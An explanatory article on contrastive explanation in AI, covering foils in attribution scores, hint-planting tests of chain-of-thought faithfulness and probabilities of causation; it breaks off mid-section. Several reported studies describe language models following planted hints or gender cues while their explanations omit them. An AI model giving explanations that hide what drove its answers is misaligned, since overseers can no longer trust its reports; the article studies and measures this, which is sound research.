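In the photo of the colobus monkey, the animal's muzzle explains why ResNet50 chose "colobus" rather than "guenon", but not why it chose a monkey rather than a washbasin. A question about what caused a label is therefore often incomplete unless it names the alternative label. Philosophers call this alternative a *contrast*, and it is also known as a *foil*.

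### Two words and three occupations

Suppose a model reads "works at a clinic, mostly on teeth" and scores three occupations, with the highest score winning. In this invented example, "clinic" adds 3.5 to the scores for both dentist and surgeon, and "teeth" adds 1.5 to the score for dentist alone.

| Words removed | Dentist | Surgeon | Accountant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 1 | Dentist |
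| "clinic" | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Accountant |
| "teeth" | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | Surgeon |

"Clinic" and "teeth" both pass the but-for test for the answer "dentist". Without "clinic", the model ranks "dentist" below "accountant" but still above "surgeon". Without "teeth", it ranks "dentist" below "surgeon" but still above "accountant". So "clinic" explains only why the model answered "dentist" rather than "accountant", and "teeth" explains only why it answered "dentist" rather than "surgeon".

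Comprehensiveness doesn't show this difference. If the model turns its scores into probabilities in the usual way (exponentials divided by their sum), the probability of "dentist" is 0.705. It falls to 0.331 without "clinic" and 0.348 without "teeth", so the two words get nearly equal comprehensiveness scores of 0.374 and 0.357.

### Lipton's condition and Miller's definition

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, traces the philosophical work on such questions. In one early example, a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton supposedly replied that it was because that's where the money is. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing at all.

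Peter Lipton proposed a general rule, the *Difference Condition*. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Dennis Temple had argued that no special rule is needed, because "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?" This reading loses the difference between one foil and another. In the occupation example, the model gives only one answer, so "dentist and not surgeon" is true exactly when "dentist" is. We would therefore cite the same two causes whichever foil we named.

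Miller turns Lipton's condition into a definition based on structural models. In simplified form, a feature's actual value, paired with an alternative value, is a contrastive cause if:

- the actual value is a cause, or part of a cause, of the actual answer;
- the alternative value would be a cause, or part of a cause, of the foil in some hypothetical situation that the model allows.

For "dentist" rather than "surgeon", only "teeth" qualifies. Removing "clinic" never produces "surgeon", whether or not "teeth" is also missing.

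The hypothetical situation matters when the foil requires several changes. In Miller's example, a program labels an image "bee" if the animal has six legs, a stinger, five eyes, compound eyes and four wings. It returns "unknown" for any combination not on its list, so all five features pass the but-for test. A fly has the same legs and eyes but no stinger and only two wings. Changing only the wings gives "unknown", and so does removing only the stinger. If we imagine both changes, the label becomes "fly", and undoing either one loses that label, so the definition counts the stinger and the wings as the contrastive causes. Someone who knows only the number of wings can give a correct but partial answer.

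### Thirty rather than sixty

We also need to say what the cause is being contrasted with. Suppose a lender's model offers 20-year mortgages only to applicants under 55, and it accepts someone aged 30. Being 30 rather than 60 caused the acceptance, since the model would have refused a 60-year-old with an otherwise identical application. Being 30 rather than 31 did not cause it, because both ages are under the limit.

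In *Contrastive Causation* (2005), Schaffer treats both contrasts as part of causation itself, so causal claims have four places: c rather than C\* causes e rather than E\*, where C\* and E\* are sets of alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes two simpler views, which add an alternative only to the cause or only to the effect. The mortgage example shows why one might want both. If the model offered 30-year-olds a lower interest rate than 31-year-olds, being 30 rather than 31 would explain the rate but not the acceptance.

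Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the witness specifies which alternative age changes the answer, but the statement "age was a cause" does not.

Attribution methods also choose alternatives, which are not always obvious to the reader. *DeltaTrace* (2026) compares each word of a prompt with the token that marks the end of a text, while *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compares it with any token that could have stood in its place. Even if both replacements were equally natural, the two scores would measure different things. Both methods measure the probability of the response the model gave, which in effect contrasts it with all other responses at once rather than with a specific foil.

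Contrasts are less helpful with preemption. McDonnell (2023) notes in *The Philosophy of X in XAI* that Suzy's throw explains why the window broke at that moment rather than slightly later, but not why it broke rather than staying intact. Yet people credit Suzy with the break itself, not just its timing. Alice's loan application had only two possible outcomes, so asking why the bank refused her "rather than accepting her" adds no information.

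### Contrastive scores for the next word

A language model chooses each word from tens of thousands of possibilities, so the choice of foil matters more than it does for a yes-or-no classifier. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three attribution methods to include one. The version based on removal is

contrastive score = fall in the answer's score − fall in the foil's score

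where both falls result from removing the same word. In the occupation example:

| Word removed | Dentist rather than surgeon | Dentist rather than accountant |
|---|---|---|
| "clinic" | 3.5 − 3.5 = 0 | 3.5 − 0 = 3.5 |
| "teeth" | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 |

"Teeth" scores 1.5 against both surgeon and accountant, but removing it changes the winner only in the comparison with surgeon. Dentist leads surgeon by 1 and accountant by 3, and removing a word reverses the order only if its score is larger than the lead. A contrastive score is therefore easier to interpret alongside the original lead.

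In one of Yin and Neubig's examples, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". A standard method attributes this mostly to "from", which explains little more than the "-ing" ending. When the question is why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", "dog" stands out, and when the alternative is "walking", "stop" does.

The researchers then used pairs of sentences in which an earlier word determines which later word is grammatical. For example, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". They ranked the earlier words by score and averaged 1 divided by the deciding word's rank, so a perfect result is 1. For this type of sentence, ranking by GPT-2's removal scores gave an average of 0.73 without a foil and 0.95 with one, compared with 0.74 for a random ranking.

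Contrastive scores did better overall across 12 sentence types. But when the deciding word came right before the answer, as in "this mouse" rather than "this mice", adding a foil reduced the average from 0.63 to 0.35, below the random ranking's 0.44. The test measures agreement with grammar, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. "Many" and "were" also indicate a plural, so GPT-2 could have relied on them instead of "teenagers".

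### Did people predict the model better?

Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had considered more likely. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, for 4,000 judgements in total. GPT-2 was right in half the sentences, so students could not do well just by choosing the correct word. Without an explanation, they guessed correctly 61.4% of the time.

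| Explanation shown | Without a foil | With a foil |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input (estimates each word's effect from the output's sensitivity to it) | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| Removal | 63.1% | 64.6% |

Adding a foil improved accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.050, the usual threshold for significance). When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, students who saw contrastive explanations guessed its choice correctly only 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. Students saw an explanation of the choice they were trying to guess, which might have given away the answer, though Yin and Neubig thought this unlikely with highlighted words.

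More recent studies often use AI models to make the predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave five models written explanations of another model's unusual behavior or mistakes, then asked them to predict its answers to altered inputs. Explanations from models without special training did not help. Explanations from trained models helped weaker predictors but made stronger ones less accurate, because their confident, specific claims about what would change the answer were often wrong. The study tested models' verbal accounts rather than attribution scores, but it shows that a specific alternative can mislead if nobody has tested it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that AI predictors can predict answers without relying on the explanations they receive, so their accuracy may reveal little about an explanation's quality.

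### Explaining a model's mistakes

When a developer investigates an error, the correct answer is a natural foil. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 926 failures by small Qwen3 models in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, using four benchmarks that covered instruction following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led the model back towards a correct answer.

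Only 17% of failures on the agent benchmark and 41% on the mathematics benchmark yielded a usable pair, as did about 20% on each of the other two. A pair counted only if the replacement led the model to a correct answer and the model had preferred the wrong token by a clear margin. Many failures of weak models have no replacement that leads to a correct answer, because the model goes wrong again later.

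The usable cases were often informative. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma where "and" would have worked. The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction did not push this model away from writing the comma, as it did in a larger model. In a separate check, masking an average of about two of the highest-scoring words was enough to turn a model away from its error.

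Many mathematical errors remained unexplained. For example, after working out that 1.0175 to the 20th power was about 1.4, a model wrote "0" as the next digit instead of "1". Highlighting the numbers in the problem cannot show where the arithmetic went wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining the error would require tracing the calculation through individual neurons.

### Counterfactual answers that stay close

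Language models usually choose words partly at random, so a changed prompt can lead to many different answers. Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that a tester can find out what a model might have answered by simply running it on the changed prompt. Other researchers have developed methods that favor answers close to the original. These methods allow a new answer only if the changed prompt raises its probability by a larger factor than it raises the original answer's.

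That preference is useful for some purposes, such as comparing models with fewer runs, but Beckers considers it unsuitable for explanation, where the aim is to find a small change to the input that produces a very different answer. A method that favors similar answers makes such changes harder to find. Beckers proposes considering only answers that are different enough, relative to the change in the prompt, and at least as probable as the original answer was. In Schaffer's terms, this specifies E\*, the set of alternatives to the effect. Beckers has not yet implemented the proposal.

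In one of Beckers's own examples, a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 at random, whatever the prompt, and it picks 1. Under the closeness requirement, a different prompt would certainly have produced 1 as well. But a fresh run will almost always produce another number, even though the prompt had no influence. Beckers's proposed rule does not solve this problem, because every other number is as probable as 1 was. Comparing the probability of 1 with that of a named foil solves it, because their ratio is the same under both prompts, so the contrastive effect is zero.

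### Does the cause depend on who asks?

Critics of contrastive accounts hold that whether C caused E should not depend on anyone's interests. If an applicant, a regulator and a developer each have a different alternative in mind, they may get three different causes of the same decision.

The usual reply is that people's interests determine which question they ask, but not its answer. Anyone who asks why the model chose "dentist" rather than "surgeon" will get the answer "teeth", whatever their reasons for asking. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, similarly doubts that philosophers should look for "the objective causal relation", because events can depend on one another in several ways, each of which can be a matter of fact.

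This reply answers the charge of subjectivity, but people can still choose a question that suits them. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, trained a model to identify 27 occupations from biographies. They compared the model's answer with one alternative, or foil, at a time, and measured the answer's share of their combined probability before and after masking names and pronouns. When the model had answered "paralegal", masking lowered that share by an average of 10.5 percentage points against "attorney", but only 0.02 points against "composer". In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys were men. A developer who reported only the comparison with "composer" would give an accurate result but conceal the model's use of demographic cues.

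A tester can guard against this by trying every foil. Jacovi and colleagues rank the foils by how much a given feature counts against each. With 27 occupations, that takes only 26 comparisons per answer. For a language model's next word, Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 foils by the evidence that GPT-2 used against them. When the answer was "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "hers". A tester could start with one foil from each group, then examine more foils in any group where a sensitive feature matters.

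## A hint planted in an exam question

A language model can also explain its answer in words. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, and most will explain an answer afterwards if asked. These explanations are a form of attribution because they name the parts of the question that supposedly led to the answer. Testers check them by planting a hint in the question and seeing whether the explanation mentions it.

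Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, follows the usual procedure:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Repeat the question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favors B.
3. If the answer moves to the hinted option, count the hint as an influence. If not, discard the case.
4. Check whether the explanation acknowledges the hint.

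The score is the share of changed answers whose explanations acknowledge the hint. The third step is a but-for test of whether the hint caused the change.

### How often models mention the hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023. They biased models toward certain options, for example by giving them worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted, but the models never mentioned the pattern in their chains of thought. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested two models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the answers that the hint had changed, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

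Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. One of Young's two classifiers first searched for key phrases, such as a professor "believes", and counted any match as acknowledgement. The other, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint. For the professor hint, the first classifier found acknowledgement in 97.3% of the answers the hint had changed, and the second in 53.9%. The result also depends on which text the tester reads. By a rough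 keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final responses.

The newest results cover stronger models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on questions that each model could usually answer. For each model, they measured how often it followed a simple hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5.

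Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asked smaller models to explain their answers afterwards. A sentence attributing a wrong option to a domain expert raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22%. One of these three attributed its answer to the expert in 6.4% of its explanations. The other two, and a fourth model, did so in fewer than 2%.

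### Answers that did not move

Young tested five hints in words over 29,880 runs. The answer moved to the hinted option in 10,276 of them, about a third, and the score counts only those runs. Other current work makes the same selection. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) computes its score only from changed answers, and *CRoS* (2026) illustrates a training method with answers that were right without the hint and wrong with it.

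Some of the discarded answers resisted the hint, but others agreed with it from the start. Suppose a model answers B without a hint and B again when the hint says B. There are at least three possibilities:

- **Redundant:** the model used both the hint and its own reasoning, and either would have been enough (overdetermination).
- **Cut off:** one of the two settled the answer before the other could act (preemption). The model may have worked out B and never used the hint, or copied the hint and never worked anything out.
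- **Idle:** the hint did nothing, and would have done nothing even if the model had been unsure.

The model answers B in all three cases, so the test cannot distinguish them. But an explanation that omits the hint is accurate if the hint had no effect, incomplete if it was redundant, and false if the model copied it.

Hint tests rarely produce such cases. Young's hints point to a random wrong option, so a hint can match the model's original answer only when that answer was wrong. If each model's errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, this would happen in about 3% to 11% of questions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) rules it out by never hinting at the original answer. Outside such tests, people often suggest correct answers.

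Counting only the answers that a hint changed can make the score too high or too low. Suppose a model relies on hints in 400 answers, and the hint changes half of them and agrees with the model's original answer in the other half. If the model mentions the hint in 50% of the changed answers but only 2% of the unchanged ones, the test gives a score of 50%, while the true rate is 26%. If it instead mentions the hint in 90% of the unchanged answers, the score is still 50%, but the true rate is 70%. At least one model may be closer to the first case. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

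The selection also hides the opposite error, where a model credits a hint that had no effect. A model that mentioned every hint would get a perfect score. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) therefore reports acknowledgement and use separately. Adjusting the activations of Gemma-3 12B raised acknowledgement from 47% to 54% and lowered unacknowledged use from 48% to 42%, while overall use of the hint stayed about the same.

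*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) also scores explanations for answers that the hint didn't change. A second model reads the explanation and predicts what the first would answer without the hint. An explanation scores well if it mentions the hint's influence when the hint changed the answer and doesn't mention any when it didn't. Training on this score made the predictions about hints 35 points more accurate. The score also builds the but-for test into the training, so if the hint and the model's own reasoning both led to the answer, an explanation that credits the hint counts as an error whenever it leads the second model to predict a different answer.

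### Ninety percent with the hint, thirty without

Random word choice can also change an answer without a hint. Suppose a model chooses B in 90% of runs with a hint and 30% without one. If a tester runs the question twice without the hint, the answer will switch to B in 0.70 × 0.30 = 21% of the pairs. If the second run includes the hint, the answer will switch to B in 0.70 × 0.90 = 63% of them. Young limits this problem by turning off random sampling as far as possible, and Dhoot and colleagues limit it by subtracting a baseline. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the answers of 15 models matched a planted preference 43% to 58% of the time. These rates include answers that would have matched anyway.

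For a single answer, we want to know how likely it is that the hint made the difference. Judea Pearl defined two quantities for such questions, and Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what data can reveal about them:

- The **probability of necessity** applies to a run that had the hint and gave B. It is the probability that the run would not have given B without the hint.
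- The **probability of sufficiency** applies to a run that had no hint and did not give B. It is the probability that adding the hint would have produced B.

Neither follows directly from the 90% and 30%, because no single run happens both with and without the hint. But the two rates do set limits. Suppose the random draws in each run fix what the model would answer in both conditions. There are then four kinds of run:

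| When the run would give B | Share, lower limit | Share, upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| With or without the hint | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Only with the hint | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Only without the hint | 0 | 0.10 |
| Never | 0.10 | 0 |

The first two rows must add up to 0.90, and the first and third to 0.30. The third row cannot exceed 0.10, because only 10% of runs with the hint fail to give B. The share that gives B only with the hint is therefore between 0.60 and 0.70. Dividing this range by 0.90, the share of hinted runs that give B, puts the probability of necessity between 0.67 and 0.78. Dividing it by 0.70, the share of unhinted runs that don't give B, puts the probability of sufficiency between 0.86 and 1.

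The lower limits are exact if the hint never turns an answer of B into something else, an assumption called *monotonicity*. The third row is then 0, and

probability of necessity = (0.90 − 0.30) / 0.90 = 0.67

Tian and Pearl point out that courts have used a version of this calculation. If exposure to a chemical more than doubles the rate of a disease, and nothing else explains the difference, more than half of the cases among exposed people would not have occurred without the exposure. The hint triples the rate of B, which is well above the doubling threshold.

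Monotonicity may not hold for hints, because a model may treat a hint as unreliable and avoid the option it names. Eftekharizadeh found that Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 16.7% of its explanations when it resisted the hint, compared with 3.1% when it followed the hint, and describes mentioning the expert while resisting the hint as open disagreement.

Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, get a single number another way, by dropping the assumption that each run has a fixed answer in both conditions. If the sampling is truly random and no hidden factor affects the answer, a run without the hint is a fresh draw. The probability of necessity is then 0.70, the chance that a fresh run without the hint gives something other than B, and the probability of sufficiency is 0.90. Both fall within the limits above.

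This works for repeated runs of one question, because the prompt is the same each time. It fails if the 90% and 30% come from running many questions once each. The model may know the answers to some questions and not others. This is a hidden factor, so we can calculate only the limits. Most hint studies report rates across questions, which are weak evidence about any one answer.

Even with enough runs, a redundant hint will have a probability of necessity close to zero, because this is still a but-for measure. The probability of sufficiency can help distinguish a redundant hint from one that has no effect. Suppose a model gives B in 95% of runs without the hint. If the rate with the hint is 99%, the probability of necessity is only 0.04 to 0.05, but the probability of sufficiency is at least 0.80, so adding the hint would produce B in most of the runs that don't give B without it. If the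 rate stays at 95% and monotonicity holds, both probabilities are 0 and the hint has no effect on whether the model gives B. The tester needs roughly 150 runs of each version to establish a gap of only 4 points. A high probability of sufficiency also doesn't show that the hint was at work in a run that would have given B anyway, since the model's own reasoning may have preempted it.

### Testing every reason in the question

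A planted hint tests one reason, chosen by the tester. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) instead tests what a question already contains. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compared a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, traits and skills. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it still chose the woman in 70% of trials. The explanations never mentioned gender.

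The method uses a second language model to list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and to rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. It then compares two numbers for each concept:

- the **causal effect**, which measures how far the distribution of answers shifts when the concept changes (the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one, averaged over the changes);
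- the **explanation-implied effect**, which is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence.

For gender in the nursing example, the raw percentages give a causal effect of 0.42 and an explanation-implied effect of 0. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two effects across all the concepts in a question. An explanation therefore scores lower if it omits influential concepts or cites irrelevant ones.

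Matton and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical exams:

| Model | Stereotype questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |

With so few questions, the ranking is uncertain. The 90% interval for GPT-4o on the stereotype questions runs from 0.24 to 0.86. The individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined, explaining that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the question left out their wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently made it decline to choose, but it did not say so in its explanations.

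The method still changes one concept at a time, so it can miss redundant reasons. In a medical question about a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude's explanations always cited the vital signs, although removing them had an effect of only 0.07. Claude may have ignored them, or it may have used them when the rest of the description also supported the same treatment. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once.

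### Planting a true explanation and a false one

Researchers have proposed many other metrics for written explanations, and the metrics often disagree. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, test them with a benchmark called Causal Diagnosticity. They tell one copy of a model that the singer Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both should say no, but for different reasons. "No, she is a researcher" is a true explanation of the first copy's answer, and "No, she is a lawyer" is a false one. A metric's *diagnosticity* is how often it scores the true explanation higher, with ties counting as half, so guessing gets 0.5.

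The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, in that order, on three of the four tasks.

| Metric | Fact checking | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens (replace the explanation with dots) | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Early answering (keep only the first third) | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Paraphrasing (reword the explanation) | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |
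| Simulatability (does it help another model predict the answer?) | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

The filler-tokens metric, a removal test applied to the explanation, did best overall. Simulatability did no better than guessing, which is unsurprising because a reader can predict "no" from either explanation. Results also depended on whether a metric recorded only a changed answer or any change in the model's confidence. On fact checking with Qwen, filler tokens scored 0.50 when only changed answers counted and 0.83 when any change in confidence did.

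These results don't show how the metrics handle redundant reasons. In the Rihanna example, the planted fact is the model's only reason to say no. The fourth task does include overlapping reasons. A model can complete "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to" with "France" because Paris is the capital or just because it is a city there. But planting facts in the prompt worked worst on this task, and Zaman and Srivastava call the task's results unreliable. The benchmark also can't assess hint tests, because it supplies ready-made explanations, while a hint test requires the model to write a new one.

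### Did the explanation draw on the hint?

When an explanation omits a hint that changed the answer, the model may have composed it without any use of the hint, or may have used the hint without naming it. Eftekharizadeh argues that transcripts cannot separate these possibilities, and that the usual evidence from inside a network needs stricter controls than it gets:

| Evidence that the explanation used the hint | What else could produce it | Control |
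|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the hint's effect | Those components matter for all fluent text | Random components of the same type and layer |
| Activations copied from the answering run change the explanation | Any foreign activations would do so | Activations from a run with a different hint |
| A direction in the activations predicts the hint, and edits along it change the explanation | The editing procedure produces the change by itself | A direction fitted to scrambled hint labels |

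In three models, every apparent success failed its control test. Copying activations from a run with the same hint shifted the prediction of the explanation's first word by 0.194, but copying them from a run with a different hint shifted it by almost as much, 0.189. In the model where editing had the largest effect, the scrambled direction produced 61% to 76% of that effect. A fourth model passed on one measure, but this may be because the real and scrambled edits differed in size.

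Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the hint is "not established". The explanation may draw on the hint by a route that these tests did not cover. The internal tests include only questions where the hint changed the answer, so they too leave out redundant hints.

When a model writes out a chain of thought, a tester can also examine the reasoning between the hint and the answer. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints can influence the answer partly through reasoning that never mentions them. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts the model from different sentences in its reasoning to find where the hint biases the answer, for instance when the model first frames the question or when it later weighs the evidence.

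### Leaving out a hint that only confirmed the answer

Someone who solves a problem and then finds the same answer at the back of the book would not usually cite the book as a reason for their answer. Similarly, a model might be right to omit from its explanation a hint that only confirmed what it had already worked out.

Zaman and Srivastava argue more broadly that an explanation has to compress a complicated computation, so one that omits the hint may only be incomplete. As evidence, they sampled 128 responses per question and estimated how often at least one of several explanations would mention the hint. With the professor hint and 16 attempts, the estimate was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B. It stayed below 50% for two Llama models, and extra attempts hardly helped with hints hidden in metadata. But a reader normally sees only one explanation. If the chance of a mention were the same every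 time, a 90% chance over 16 attempts would mean only about 13% for each.

Their argument concerns hints that changed the model's answer. The case for omitting a hint is stronger when it only confirmed the answer. An explanation should not mention a hint that had no effect, or one that the model's own reasoning preempted. If the hint was redundant, omitting it makes the explanation incomplete but doesn't mislead a reader who only wants to know whether the model would have given the same answer without it.

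The defense fails if the model copied the hint and then wrote out a derivation that played no part in producing the answer. The model would have given the same answer without the hint, but its explanation is false. Since the outputs don't distinguish this case from the others, getting the same answer without the hint is not enough to excuse leaving the hint out of the explanation.

Saying that a hint "merely confirmed" an answer can also understate its effect. If a model chooses B in 70% of runs without the hint and 99% with it, the model usually would have chosen B anyway, but the probability of necessity is still about 0.3. This means the hint made the difference in roughly three of every ten B answers given with it, and we can't tell from the answer alone which ones those were.

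How much the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Leaving out a redundant hint matters little to a student checking a homework answer, but it matters a lot to a company that wants to know whether a model uses leaked answer keys, because a model that relies on a correct key today may follow a wrong one tomorrow. The company could rerun the question with a key that gives a different option. If the answer changes to match the key, such keys can influence the model, though it may still have worked out the original answer without relying on the key.

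## What a definition of "drove the answer" has to specify

A hint that only confirmed what a model had already worked out drove the answer in one sense and not in another. More testing cannot settle which sense is right. "This feature drove the answer" is neither true nor false until someone has fixed the following:

1. The variables in the structural model. Alice's refusal has a joint cause if the model contains only her gender, her credit and the decision, and a single cause if it also records whether she failed a credit check.
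2. The contrasts. Someone must state which other value the feature might have had, and which other answer the model might have given.
3. The admissible edits. These settle what counts as removing a feature, and whether features that depend on it change too.
4. Sets or single features. If only two copies of a fact together pass the test, each copy might be a cause, part of a cause or neither.
5. The use of the internal process. A definition may ignore it, read it or let the tester hold parts of it fixed.
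6. The grading. If causes come in degrees, the degrees need a meaning, such as how many other changes it takes before the feature matters.

Several proposals fill in this list differently. The fact stated twice and Alice's refused loan show where they disagree. In the loan example, Alice's bank runs its first program, which checks gender before credit.

### Averaging over witnesses

The modified Halpern-Pearl definition asks whether at least one witness exists. Urbaniak and colleagues replace that question with an average in their measure, Probabilistic Causal Impact. The analyst supplies a causal model, including its chance factors, and three further ingredients:

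- a probability distribution for choosing which features to change together and which other variables to hold at their actual values;
- a probability distribution for choosing the alternative values;
- a rule for scoring the outcomes.

To score one feature, a computer draws a set of features that includes it, a set of variables to hold fixed, and values for the chance factors. It runs the model once with the drawn features at their actual values and once with those features changed. For a yes-or-no outcome, the draw scores 1 if the first run reproduces the actual outcome and the second does not. The final score is the average over many draws, with sets that leave the feature out counted as 0.

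Suppose the analyst changes gender, credit or both with equal probability, and holds F, the record of a failed check, fixed in half the draws. Alice gets the loan in three of the six equally likely combinations. Gender changes in all three, and credit changes in two of them. The table also shows the results for other choices.

| What the analyst changes and holds | Gender | Credit |
|---|---|---|
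| One or both features, F sometimes held | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| One or both features, nothing held | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| One feature at a time, F sometimes held | 1/4 | 0 |
| One feature at a time, nothing held | 0 | 0 |

The rows with nothing held also give the scores for two copies of a fact, 1/3 each or 0 each.

Urbaniak and colleagues use a less rigid bank that checks 20% of women and 90% of men. They report scores of 0.263 for Alice's gender and 0.199 for her credit. If F is not available to hold fixed, the order reverses, with 0.210 for gender and 0.240 for credit. (These figures come from drawing the features separately for the two runs. With one shared draw, the paper's stated default, the scores with F would be 0.394 for gender and 0.298 for credit.) They want credit to keep a share because the bank might have checked Alice after all. In the rigid bank that cannot happen, yet credit still scores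 1/3, only because the analyst sometimes changes it along with gender. An entry that the bank never uses, such as shoe size, would score above zero for the same reason.

The link to Halpern's definition is firmer for sets than for these single-feature scores. Urbaniak and colleagues hold the chance factors fixed and add up a set's scores over all witnesses. They prove that the total is positive exactly when the set meets AC1 and AC2. The proof assumes that the analyst gives every permitted combination and alternative some probability and that no listed feature is fully determined by the others. Continuous variables need some further conditions. The actual causes are then exactly the sets that have a positive total and contain no smaller set with a positive total.

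Choosing only the highest-scoring set of inputs can miss causes. Suppose an analyst knows the answer but not which of two copies the document contained, treats every possibility as equally likely, and gives smaller sets more weight. One copy alone then scores higher than the pair, even though the pair is the cause whenever both copies are present.

### Ten checks and a long row of bottles

To test the measure, the researchers built a model whose outcome is a sum. Two variables always contribute, only the larger of two others contributes, one contributes only when a gate is open, and one does nothing. The scores met ten of the twelve expectations the researchers had considered about which variable should rank above which, and both failures concern the gated variable. Its score exceeded the idle variable's by 0.112 with the gate closed, which is within the tolerance of 0.151, and by 0.250 with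 the gate open, which is outside it. But the 95% interval for the increase, −0.081 to 0.365, includes zero, so the test does not establish that opening the gate raised the score. The gated variable is also an imperfect stand-in for Alice's credit, since it adds to a total and would not have produced the outcome by itself.

The scaling test repeats the story of Suzy and Billy with many bottles, and the method has to identify which thrower was responsible at each one. Exact search stops working at 17 variables, while the averaging method continued to between 73 and 145. It named the right thrower more than 85% of the time up to about 60 variables according to the main text, and up to 73 to 89 according to the appendix. Guessing would give 50%. With the same number of draws, holding witnesses fixed raised average accuracy from 86% to 94%.

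Random sampling suits this problem because exactly one thrower is responsible at each bottle, and a successful witness still works when more variables are added to it. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, finding a rare witness by sampling takes as much computation as trying every option. With 20 variables, each either held or released, there are 1,048,576 choices. If only one of them reveals the dependence, 1,000 random draws have about a 0.1% chance of including it. If 15 of the 20 variables make no difference, one draw in 32 succeeds on average.

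Averaging can also hide a cause, no matter how many draws the analyst takes. Suppose an attention head matters only when eight backup heads are all frozen, and the analyst freezes each of them half the time. The head's true average effect is then at most 1/256, which a tester could easily take for no effect, even though the head would be a cause under the modified definition.

### Explanations that someone can act on

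Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, defines actual causation in terms of what a person could do with an explanation. In his example, a bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings are 30% of income plus an initial deposit, and everyone with more than a million in savings has a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box therefore gets a loan, but renting a box does not help anyone qualify for the loan.

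Beckers distinguishes three ways in which some features can be enough for an outcome:

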